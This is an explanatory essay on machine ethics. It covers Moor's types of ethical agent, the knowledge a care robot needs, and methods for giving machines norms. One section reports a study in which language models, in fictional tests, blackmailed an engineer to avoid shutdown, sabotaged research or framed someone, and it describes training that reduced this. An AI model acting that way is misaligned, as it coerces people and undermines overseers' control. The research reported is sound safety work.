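# What an artificial moral agent has to know: moral rules, facts, consequences, the classification of acts, and moral perception

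## What is an explicit ethical agent, and what does it have to know?

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. Researchers often call such a machine an artificial moral agent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some authors use the phrase to mean a machine with rights and responsibilities, while others borrow "agent" from software engineering, where the word implies neither. The second sense is enough for asking what a machine must know to act well, so here an artificial moral agent is any artificial system that people design to make moral decisions.

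An explicit ethical agent is a machine that represents moral considerations and reasons from them when it decides what to do. The term comes from the philosopher James Moor, who sorted agents into four kinds in 2006, and most of the philosophical interest is in this one.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

An ethical-impact agent is one whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anybody intended it. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor gives the example of a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Another example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.

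Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, mostly about safety or security. For example, a warning device alerts pilots when the ground is near, and a cash machine checks that the money is there before paying out the right sum. Moor describes this as built-in virtue, and says that machines can have built-in vice too. A computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit unethical agent.

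An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, decide what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between its principles. Moor says such a machine acts from ethics and not merely according to it. In 2009 he had no real example, so he used Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act.

Ordinary adult humans can do all this too, and they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor calls them full ethical agents. He thought full agents were too ambitious a goal for engineers and implicit agents too modest a one. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) still names explicit agents as the field's main target.

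Of the machines on this scale that engineers are trying to build, only the explicit kind needs moral knowledge of its own. Take the cash machine. It needs plenty of information, such as the balance and the daily limit, but it does not need to know that cheating customers is wrong. Its engineers knew that, and they turned what they knew into accurate accounting. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) describes the general pattern: the rules that connect facts to actions follow from ethical principles, but the program does not represent those principles. Where the range of facts and rules is small, the same work holds, designers can always manage things this way. Once they can no longer work out the cases in advance, the machine has to hold the moral premises itself. (A full ethical agent needs them as well, but what sets it apart from an explicit one is its metaphysical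 features, not a further stock of knowledge.)

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* that the most important norms are too vague and too sensitive to context to be much use to an agent that can't reason about how to apply them. Their example is a self-driving car that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. People would want the car to break the rule, but a list of forbidden moves won't produce that behaviour.

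Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles. One real robot is a borderline case. Its builders wrote in Scientific American that it was, to their knowledge, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. However, it could choose among only a few options, such as whether to keep reminding a patient to take medicine or to accept the patient's refusal.

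Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents by their internal logic. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues raise the deeper objection that nobody can reliably work out that logic in a complex system. They would judge a machine from the outside, and count it as explicitly ethical in a given choice if a theory of which options are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory does, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always pick an ethical option. By this test, a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the course with the highest utility is only implicitly ethical.

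That last verdict seems right, because the moral knowledge belonged to whoever filled in the table. The demand for unpredictability is harder to accept. It would exclude a robot that reasons well from moral premises just because its makers can prove that it will never betray a patient. Moor's version is more useful for working out what the reasoning requires.

Moor called even a sophisticated explicit ethical robot futuristic, but large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have made that description out of date. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports how models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and five other developers answered questions about their ethical principles and responded to five classic dilemmas. The models mostly reached similar judgements, emphasised fairness, context and minimising harm, and could explain their apparent reasoning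 in detail. Moor had proposed persuasive justifications as the most credible evidence of ethical competence, so by his standard these systems are serious candidates for explicit ethical agents. However, a fluent justification doesn't prove that the principle cited in it produced the decision.

### One decision, taken apart

Suppose that a robot looks after an elderly man in his home. One evening he refuses his medicine and asks the robot not to tell his daughter. The robot has three norms to go by, a norm being any moral rule, principle or duty that requires, forbids or permits something: keep confidences, prevent serious harm, do not deceive. Then the daughter rings to ask how her father is. Written out in full, the robot's reasoning might go like this:

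1. Keep a patient's confidences, unless keeping them would let him come to serious harm.
2. He has refused tonight's dose, he understands what the medicine is for, and he has asked that his daughter not hear of it.
3. Missing one dose will not do him serious harm.
4. Telling his daughter would be breaking a confidence.
5. So the robot should not tell her.

Line 1 is a norm. Line 2 describes the state of affairs, and line 3 is a forecast. Line 4 is easy to overlook. Norms cover act-types, kinds of act such as lying or breaking a confidence, whereas the robot can only ever perform an act-token: these words, to this woman, at ten past eight. Judging that the particular act belongs to the kind that the norm covers is classification. (Strictly, the conclusion follows from lines 1, 3 and 4. Line 2 does its work by supporting the other two, since there would be no confidence to break if he had not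 asked.)

A robot could hold all four premises in memory and never begin the argument. It could answer the daughter's question from its log, "evening dose declined", because it never registered that the man's request made any moral difference. So the robot also has to know that something in the situation matters morally, and what that is. This fifth piece of knowledge isn't a premise in the argument. The philosopher Lawrence Blum makes the point about people in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994). An agent's sound principles and skilful deliberation may be useless unless she sees the situation as a moral one. *Mistakes We Make* (2002), a philosophy dissertation, holds that recognition comes before deliberation and decision in every moral judgement, and that recognition itself draws on moral principles and concepts. Both works call this recognition "moral perception", a broad use of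 the term that leaves open whether anyone literally perceives a moral property.

An error can start in any of the five places. Without the norm against deceiving, the robot could easily keep the secret by telling the daughter that her father took his tablet. The robot also needs some idea of how much each norm weighs. In line 1, confidentiality is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty in the same situation overrides it. A robot that treated it as absolute would keep the secret even while the man slipped into a coma.

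The state of affairs includes what people believe, want and have agreed to, and a camera can record little of that. The man may have agreed last month that his daughter could see his medication record, or he may be confused tonight and mistake the tablet for something else. Either fact could change the conclusion even if the norms stayed the same.

The forecast depends first on the drug. A missed vitamin tablet does nothing, while a missed dose of insulin may put him in hospital. It also depends on how people react. The daughter may drive over and quarrel with him, and he may never tell the robot anything again.

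The robot can have all these facts and still not know how to classify an act. If it answers that he has had a quiet evening, its answer may be literally true and still deceive her. Neither the rule against deceiving nor a better record of the evening settles whether it does.

Noticing starts an agent's reasoning, and it can also reveal the moral properties of an act. A man who mutters his request and looks away may be ashamed, and a robot that repeats its reminder in front of a visitor humiliates him. Being humiliating is a moral property of that act, and a carer who misses it will not look for the norm that forbids the act.

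### What it means for a machine to know

In a functional sense, a robot knows that the man refused his medicine if it reliably holds the information and acts on it much as a competent carer would. Many philosophers would hesitate to say that a machine knows anything, but Moor defends this way of talking by comparing it to chess. A chess computer lacks consciousness but still plays well, because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. Moor also relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which is predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs and desires. One can take that stance towards a word processor without supposing that it really believes anything about spelling. Whether a moral agent also needs understanding or consciousness is a separate question.

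Functional knowledge includes both knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous in the 1940s, and it matters for what an engineer would have to build. The first kind can be stored as sentences, such as "confidences deserve protection", "the patient refused at eight o'clock" or "one missed dose is harmless". The second is a skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* observes that even a person with a full set of sound principles needs judgement to tell whether a principle applies and what exactly it requires. Adding a rule about how to apply the principle would not remove this need, because that rule would have to be applied too.

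Norms, facts and forecasts look mostly like knowledge-that, although finding them out takes skill. Classification and noticing look mostly like knowledge-how. A machine can have one form without the other. A program may contain every relevant sentence and still sort cases badly, and a trained network may distinguish a breach of confidence from a harmless remark without containing the sentence "keep confidences" anywhere. Moor allowed that programmers might write the ethical knowledge into a large script, or that a neural net might acquire it through training.

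### Other lists of what a moral agent needs

The division into five comes from analyzing the example and has no standard source. Several published lists overlap with it, and they differ largely because they were written to answer different questions.

Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, says that an accountable agent needs two capacities, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. He divides this knowledge into four abilities. The agent must understand moral concepts such as "good" and "obligatory". It must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. It must identify the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant, and it must apply the rules correctly in paradigm situations. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues,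 2020) reproduces his formal definition, which requires an agent to be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules "correctly in the paradigm cases".

Himma's paradigm cases are easy to classify. Someone with the required ability can tell, for example, that the rule governing murder forbids setting fire to a person. Being able to classify such cases is a reasonable minimum condition for accountability, but it is not enough for the care robot, because "he has had a quiet evening" is not a clear-cut lie. Himma's list also has no separate entry for foresight, although his cases depend on it, because pulling the trigger of a loaded gun is killing only if someone dies as a result.

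The minimum requirements in *Exploratory moral code*, Sean Welsh's 2019 doctoral thesis, do include foresight. Welsh set up test cases, wrote programs to pass them, and concluded that moral reasoning requires at least representations of classification, causation and evaluation. Causation is represented by directed acyclic graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from cause to effect and never loop back. Evaluation covers duties and what to do when they clash. The program works out which option is better by using tiers of human interests, including fairness, autonomy and basic physical needs. The care robot's problem would be a clash between two of those tiers, the man's autonomy and his physical needs.

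Welsh uses "classification" in a wider sense than line 4 of the robot's reasoning requires. In the Human-Robot Interaction podcast's *The Good Robot* (2020), he defined ethics as the classification of actions and states as right or wrong, which is the final verdict. Classification in the narrower sense comes a step earlier. It identifies telling the daughter as breaking a confidence, whatever one then concludes about breaking it.

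Welsh's minimum does not list noticing separately, and Himma comes close to it only with the ability to see which facts make a rule relevant. Moor gives it more attention when he discusses the obstacles to ethical robots. Without empathy, he writes, robots would sometimes overlook human needs or fail to appreciate them. He proposes a database of human needs and their behavioural signs, so that a robot could infer what it can't feel. Moor considered the lack of common sense a more serious obstacle, probably the most serious. The care robot would need common sense both to establish facts and to predict consequences. It would have to know, for example, that a tablet in the plant pot has not been taken, and that a daughter who gets an evasive answer will worry.

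Philosophers who study moral responsibility have a partly similar list of what an agent must be aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* includes awareness of an act's consequences and of its moral significance, and reports a dispute about what the second requires. A man may believe that his act will harm Mary without believing that it is wrong. Some philosophers think this belief about the harm is all the moral awareness that blame requires, and that he doesn't need moral knowledge as such. If they are right, being blameworthy takes less knowledge than being an explicit ethical agent, because a robot that responded to harm but represented no consideration against causing it would have nothing to reason from in Moor's sense.

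### How the demands vary with the moral theory

How much of each sort of knowledge a machine needs depends partly on the moral theory that its designers choose. Act utilitarianism applies a single principle, to maximise overall well-being, to every individual act. James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), listed what a robot would need for theories of this family, which judge acts by their consequences. It needs a way to describe the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a means of predicting where each would lead, and a method of evaluating the result. The evaluation has the general form

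Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ measures how well off person i would be and wᵢ is the weight that this person receives. A utilitarian gives everyone equal weight, and an egoist gives everyone else zero. The robot performs the action with the highest total.

In this formula, confidentiality and honesty count only through their effects, so the agent has almost no need to classify acts and depends more on description and forecasting. The formula still contains norms in compressed form, because somebody has to decide what p measures and who counts as a person. Gips asks about people in terminal comas, whales and robots. His list also includes generating options, which the five leave out. "Would you like to ring her yourself?" may be the best thing the care robot could say to the man, but the robot has to generate that option before it can choose it.

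Rule-based or deontological ethics judges an act by whether it accords with the applicable rules and duties. The agent's state of mind also matters a good deal. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of John, who means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. A Kantian will still call his action wrong. On the usual versions of such a theory, a bad outcome that nobody intended or negligently caused does not count against the act. The agent mainly needs to know the rules, their exceptions and their order of importance, and to classify acts correctly. It also needs to forecast consequences when a rule mentions harm.

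Virtue ethics evaluates an act by whether it shows good character, such as kindness or courage. The care robot can do very little with the instruction "Be kind" until it can see what kindness would be with this man tonight. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that machine-ethics researchers have seldom used the theory. One difficulty is that nobody can establish that a machine is virtuous just by watching what it does, because its reasons for acting matter too.

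Builders disagree about which ethical theory is easiest to implement. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, favours consequences, because a robot can estimate them with an internal simulation. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot with rule-based or virtue ethics. Gips expected more from rules, because he saw a tremendous problem in predicting people's happiness in amounts that can be compared or added up. The two views are compatible, because a simulation may well predict whether someone will fall but is much less help in predicting how people will feel.

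The gradings in the table are rough inferences from these demands, and variants of the theories would be graded differently. A rule utilitarian, for example, follows the rules that maximise well-being in the long run, and from day to day would need much the same knowledge as someone with a rule-based ethics.

| What the agent has to know | Act utilitarianism | Rule-based ethics | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
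| Norms | Light: one principle, plus a measure of well-being | Heavy: many rules, with exceptions and priorities | Moderate: a set of virtues, few exact rules |
| State of affairs | Heavy: everyone affected, and how well off they are | Moderate: the facts that the rules mention, including intentions and promises | Heavy: what people need and feel, and the agent's own reasons |
| Consequences | Heavy: a forecast for every option | Light, except where a rule mentions harm | Moderate: enough to act with care |
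| Classification | Light: an act needs no label beyond "best available" | Heavy: every rule covers a kind of act | Heavy: is this act kind, or merely polite? |
| Moral properties | Light: only well-being matters in itself | Moderate: the agent must notice that a rule is in play | Heavy: much of virtue lies in noticing |

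## How can a machine know which moral rules hold?

The care robot reasoned from the norm that it should keep a patient's confidences unless doing so would let him come to serious harm. Someone might object that the exception is too narrow, and that the patient's daughter has a right to know. The robot can know who is right only if there is a correct answer, people can find it, and a machine can get it from them. Engineers work only on the last condition, but they can't ignore the other two, because a machine that gets its norms from people also gets their mistakes.

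Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a society that approved of slavery was mistaken. Sceptics deny that there are moral facts, or that anyone can know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* sets out one sceptical argument that goes back to David Hume. The argument is that a moral judgement by itself gives a person some motive to act, while a belief does so only with the help of a desire, so moral judgements are not beliefs and can't be knowledge. Both premises are disputed. A sceptic who wants robots to treat patients decently can still ask how a machine could acquire the norms that well-informed people accept after careful thought.

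If there are moral rules to know, people have tried to learn them in three ways, and engineers have tried versions of all three. Some philosophers derive principles from reason alone. Others treat judgements about cases as evidence, and revise principles and judgements against each other until they fit, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Most people learn their norms from parents and teachers, long before they can check them. Whether someone understands a norm they hold only on another's word is a separate question.

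### Rules that designers write

The most direct method is to write the norms down. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots should do only what can be proved permissible under an ethical code that humans have selected. The proofs use deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. In the standard version, O(p) means that it ought to be the case that p, and by one axiom O(p) and O(not-p) never both hold. That version doesn't specify who ought to act, so the proposal uses a later one with a symbol for "this agent ought to see to it that p".

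In their example, two robots work in an intensive care unit at night. R1 tends a patient on life support, and could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 tends a patient in extreme pain, and could delay a costly painkiller to save the hospital money. The designers consider four codes. Code J, a harsh utilitarian one, requires R1 to switch off the life support, and J* also requires R2 to delay the drug. Code O forbids R2 to delay the drug, and O* also forbids R1 to switch off the life support. The designers rank the possible outcomes, with proper care for both patients at the top. They then search for a proof that the top outcome follows from each code, and find one only for O*.

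Such a proof is useful because it covers every case within the reach of the formalised code, while tests can show only that a robot has behaved well so far. Words such as "harm" still leave room for interpretation, however, and the proof shows only that the robot will follow the code, which could be a bad one. The procedure selected O* because the designers had already decided which outcome was best. If they had ranked the death and the untreated pain highest, the same procedure would have selected J*.

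The justification for the norms is therefore whatever argument the overseers had for choosing them. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this and take no side between ethical theories. They would let a hospital use utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and a duty-based approach to mercy killing. People who disagree have to settle the matter before the robot starts work. If the logic yields no verdict, the robot stops and a team of humans decides. Where humans can't formulate a code, Bringsjord and colleagues advise against using robots for life-or-death work.

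Even an agreed code can break down once somebody has done wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm discovered this problem in 1963, and it has a medical version:

1. O(s): Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. ¬s → O(¬t): if he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he doesn't perform it.

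The standard logic derives O(s) → O(t) from line 2, so by line 1 Jones ought to tell the patient. Lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The axiom rules out both obligations holding at once, so an ordinary lapse produces a contradiction. Some deontic logics can handle such cases, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to mechanise them. A care robot would need such a logic, since much of its work starts from a lapse, such as a missed dose.

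### Principles derived from the coherence of reasons

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, look for norms that don't depend on an overseer's preferences. They begin from the idea that an action, unlike a sneeze, is something an agent does for reasons. If those reasons justify the action for one agent, consistency requires that they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. So an agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. This requirement is called the generalization principle, and it descends from Kant's universal law.

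Take someone who steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. Write C₁(a) for "a wants an item on display", C₂(a) for "a can get away with stealing it" and A(a) for "a steals it". His plan is

C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

where the arrow means that a regards the conditions as justifying the act. The generalization principle turns this plan into a test proposition, a statement that has to be true if the plan is to be ethical:

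◇ₐ P( ∀x[C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)] ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) )

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The test proposition is that the thief can rationally believe that everyone might steal under these conditions while he still gets away with it. This is false, because shops would lock up their watches, so the theft is wrong.

The test is attractive for machine ethics because ethical reasoning determines which proposition must be true, and observation can establish whether it is, for instance through asking shopkeepers what they would do if theft became widespread. A machine can learn such answers from data. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip because it is quicker fails the same test if other drivers would then start to ignore sirens. The care robot would also fail if it told the daughter, just to spare her worry, that her father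 had taken his tablet. If carers always lied for that reason, nobody would find their reports reassuring.

Kim and colleagues add two more principles. A plan must respect autonomy, meaning it must not conflict with another person's ethical plans unless she has given informed consent. Pulling a woman out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not violate her autonomy, because she planned to cross only if no car was coming. Among the plans that pass both tests, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most total utility.

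On this approach, the justification for moral principles comes from what it is to act for a reason, not from popular opinion. Opinions still matter as facts that affect what a principle requires. In some places, drivers expect others to pull out without waiting for a gap, and they make room. Elsewhere, pulling out this way causes accidents, so the same principle yields different traffic rules. If two people disagree about a principle itself, at least one of them has made a mistake in reasoning.

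This approach relies heavily on consistency, and Kim and colleagues don't try to defend the underlying theory in full. One difficulty is how to describe an agent's reasons. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, imagine an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and the traffic is heavy. Described that narrowly, his plan passes the test, because the circumstances are rare and the city would probably not crack down. They reply that his true reason is the more general one that it is important to be on time, because he would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children. That may be true of the driver, but a machine has no reasons behind the ones in its program, so Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent and test the programmer's reasons.

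Oddly, the autonomy test can also approve an act that is nearly certain to cause a crash. In one case, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking passes the test because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails because it is inconsistent with whatever the pedestrian had planned to do next. This verdict looks right, but the reasoning would be exactly the same if the car behind had a family inside and were nearly certain to crash. The utility principle is never applied, because only one plan survives the test.

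### Weights learned from experts' verdicts

A hospital's staff might accept several duties and still not know which should take priority when they conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross, who introduced the idea of prima facie duties, offered no formula for deciding. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who built the medicine-reminding robot mentioned earlier, tried to derive one from cases on which ethicists agree.

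Their program MedEthEx dealt with a single type of dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each of three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. Hooker and Kim give the scores for a similar choice, in which a patient declines a medicine that would only make him a little more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer.

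| | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Difference | 0 | +2 | −4 |

Notifying gains two points of benefit but loses four of autonomy, and the ethicists' verdict is not to notify. MedEthEx received four cases with verdicts like this one and searched for a rule, expressed as minimum differences on each duty, that would reproduce them. The rule it found gave the correct answer in the other 14 possible cases of the dilemma. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm at all or severely violate the duty to do good.

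In a different version of the example, the man badly needs the medicine, and he is confused tonight, so his refusal is only partly autonomous. Notifying might score +2, +2 and −1, and not notifying −2, −2 and +1, so the rule now favours notifying. Read strictly, the rule would never support challenging a fully autonomous refusal, however much harm would follow, and many doctors would question that.

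Fourteen out of 14 is a good result, but the problem was very small. There were only two options, and a human had to supply the scores. The Andersons' later program GenEth applies the method more widely by working through cases with an ethicist. It adds new features or duties when two cases that deserve different verdicts would otherwise look the same.

The justification comes from Ross, who held that the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of science. Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' intuitions deserve this standing, but their evidence was indirect. They relied on a review of whether ethicists behave as they say people should. Kim and colleagues later cited studies of the judgements themselves and concluded that professional ethicists are as open to bias and irrelevant influences as anybody else.

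Hooker and Kim also object to the scoring. Suppose a company uses false testimony to get an innocent manager jailed, which benefits ten thousand shareholders. They argue that to condemn this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This arithmetic assumes that the system adds up benefits across people and then trades the total off against autonomy. MedEthEx did neither, because it compared each duty's difference with a learned minimum. Their example does show, however, that a scale that stops at 2 can't register how many people an act affects.

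When the experts disagree, a machine has no verdict to learn from. The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions in such cases. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may face such a case anyway, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The care robot, for example, is already on the phone with the daughter and will have to say something.

### Norms absorbed from many people's judgements

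A builder who worries that a few experts may be biased might prefer to ask many ordinary people. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict. It judges that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On situations outside its training data, its verdicts matched those of the human judges 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, matched them 79.5% of the time without special training for the task.

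Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi no rule about bears. They think this is the point of the method, because abstract rules conflict in ordinary life. For example, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. They also wanted to keep their own moral opinions out of the system as far as possible. They justify the method by citing Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's judgements about cases and search for the principles behind them. But Rawls wanted competent judges, who were reasonable, informed and sympathetic. Delphi's judges were mostly educated white Americans who were paid to do the work online.

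So the 92.8% measures how well Delphi predicts what these people would say. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the judgements are correct. They warn that the data contain the judges' shared prejudices, and they report that Delphi's answers take limited account of other cultures. To correct this, they propose adding top-down principles that can override the crowd's judgements. Rawls later moved in the same direction.

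Kim and colleagues raise a more basic objection to any such system, which is that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion, and "most people judge that p is wrong" is a factual premise. One can add the premise that machines ought to judge as people do, but that premise needs a defence. The logic is hard to fault, but the objection matters less if judgements serve as evidence. A thermometer reading doesn't logically entail the temperature either, and people rely on thermometers because they have grounds for thinking them accurate. They have no comparable grounds for trusting Delphi's judges on the questions that whole populations have got wrong before.

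Delphi's answers mostly leave out disagreement. Each is a single judgment, such as "it's rude", with no estimate of how many people would reject it. A norm that is common elsewhere but rare among the judges is unlikely to appear in the answers.

### Constitutions, and training on reasons

Developers of large language models now also write out norms in long documents and train the models on them. Anthropic's document for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, describes how Claude should act and explains why. As with the rules of Bringsjord and colleagues, people write the norms down, but no theorem prover enforces them. Training has to make the model act as the document describes.

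In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to do that. They started from the finding that, in fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one sample of reasoning, a model wrote that using the engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, called the matter an ethical grey area, and went ahead because its main directive was to serve American interests. Its reasoning included the norm and more or less classified the act, but gave the norm too little weight.

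Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the transcripts behaved the same way but also reasoned about its values before declining.

A third dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives careful advice in line with the constitution, did better still for its size. Training on 3 million tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word) brought the rate to about 1%. Matching that with examples resembling the test took 85 million tokens. The improvement from the advice data was also more likely to reflect something general, because giving advice in a chat is quite unlike being tempted to blackmail someone. Training directly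 on test-like cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

In the most important step in making the advice data, Claude reread each draft answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%. Evidently the constitution's text alone was not enough, and the examples had to come from a model that could already judge what the text required.

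Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. Models that remembered more of the constitution tended to behave better, which is some evidence that they were not merely reciting it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. And in one scenario Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so it did not yet reliably know the norm.

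The evidence is mixed on how far such gains spread. Kutasov and colleagues found that they survived further training, and Anthropic has used the methods on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. But their tests cover a limited set of situations, and they say that they don't fully understand why the methods work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that a model scored much the same on realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones. The documents and the model differed from Anthropic's, so this doesn't refute the Anthropic result, but it does suggest that the details matter a good deal. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape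 Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The norms in a constitution are only as good as the reasons behind them, and training a model on those reasons does not make them sound. The company also decides whose view prevails when people disagree. One of the instructions that Kutasov and colleagues used to generate good examples was that the AI should object loudly to a rule it finds unjust, argue for changing it, and leave the final decision to humans. This policy is sensible when nobody can yet verify the machine's moral knowledge, but it would also keep the machine obedient when it was right and the humans were wrong.

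### When people disagree about the norms

Moral disagreement is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the right norms by asking people. People can agree that capital punishment deters nobody and still disagree about whether it is ever just. Some philosophers conclude that if informed and intelligent people can't resolve such disputes, it may be because there is no truth to find.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if another explanation is as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several. Many moral disputes rest on disagreements about religion, human psychology or economics. Self-interest, ideology or fear may distort people's judgement. Moral facts may also be very complicated, so that disputes about them last as long as disputes in a difficult science. The extent of disagreement is also easy to exaggerate. People everywhere seem to value kindness,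 fairness and loyalty, and everyone agrees that one should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning toddler, even if it ruins a new suit. But people stop agreeing when values conflict, or when the toddler belongs to a group they regard as outsiders.

A machine can therefore rely fairly safely on the short list of duties, but not on their weights. Most people the care robot meets will agree that confidences matter, but many will disagree about when a daughter's worry matters more.

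In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) suggest that a machine should store several ethical theories and switch between them. Each theory takes up only a few kilobytes, so a machine has room for several. They argue that a machine with only one theory would be at odds with everyone who holds a different one. They imagine a kitchen robot whose obese and unhappy owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot that follows ethical egoism on the owner's behalf will bake them, while a utilitarian robot will refuse because of the harm to public health.

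In Rautenbach and Keet's runaway train example, an automatic system acting for a railway company can let the train kill five people or divert it so that it kills one worker. Under the Kantian and divine-command settings, the system leaves the train alone. Under the utilitarian setting, it diverts the train to save lives. It also diverts the train under the egoist setting, but because five deaths would make a worse headline for the company. An owner who may choose the theory may choose one on which only the owner's interests count. Rautenbach and Keet have a good way to represent what different people believe about morality, but the robot would still need a reason to act on the father's theory and not the daughter's, and that reason would be another norm.

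### Can anyone write the rules down?

The difficulties so far have been finding the right rules and agreeing on them. John McDowell argued in his 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason" that no set of rules would be enough, a thesis known as uncodifiability. He starts from the virtuous person, who reliably sees what a situation requires of her. McDowell regards this as a kind of knowledge, but denies that it consists in applying a set of principles, even unconscious ones, to the facts. He thinks no such set could capture any reasonable adult's moral outlook. However carefully she wrote her principles down, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would strike her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind.

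McDowell argues that moral judgement can be rational even if no formula makes one verdict consistent with the last. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. We can give him a further rule, but he may misapply that too. So even in arithmetic, going on correctly ultimately depends on a shared sense of what counts as the same. Since nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is irrational, the lack of a formula doesn't show that moral judgement is irrational either.

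This counts heavily against a code that a theorem prover applies on its own, but less against Delphi or Claude. Although a neural network is a finite program that runs mechanically, McDowell's thesis is about rules that somebody could state and follow in place of judgement, and a network's billions of numerical weights are not rules of that sort. His argument leaves open whether a network could acquire the virtuous person's sensitivity through training.

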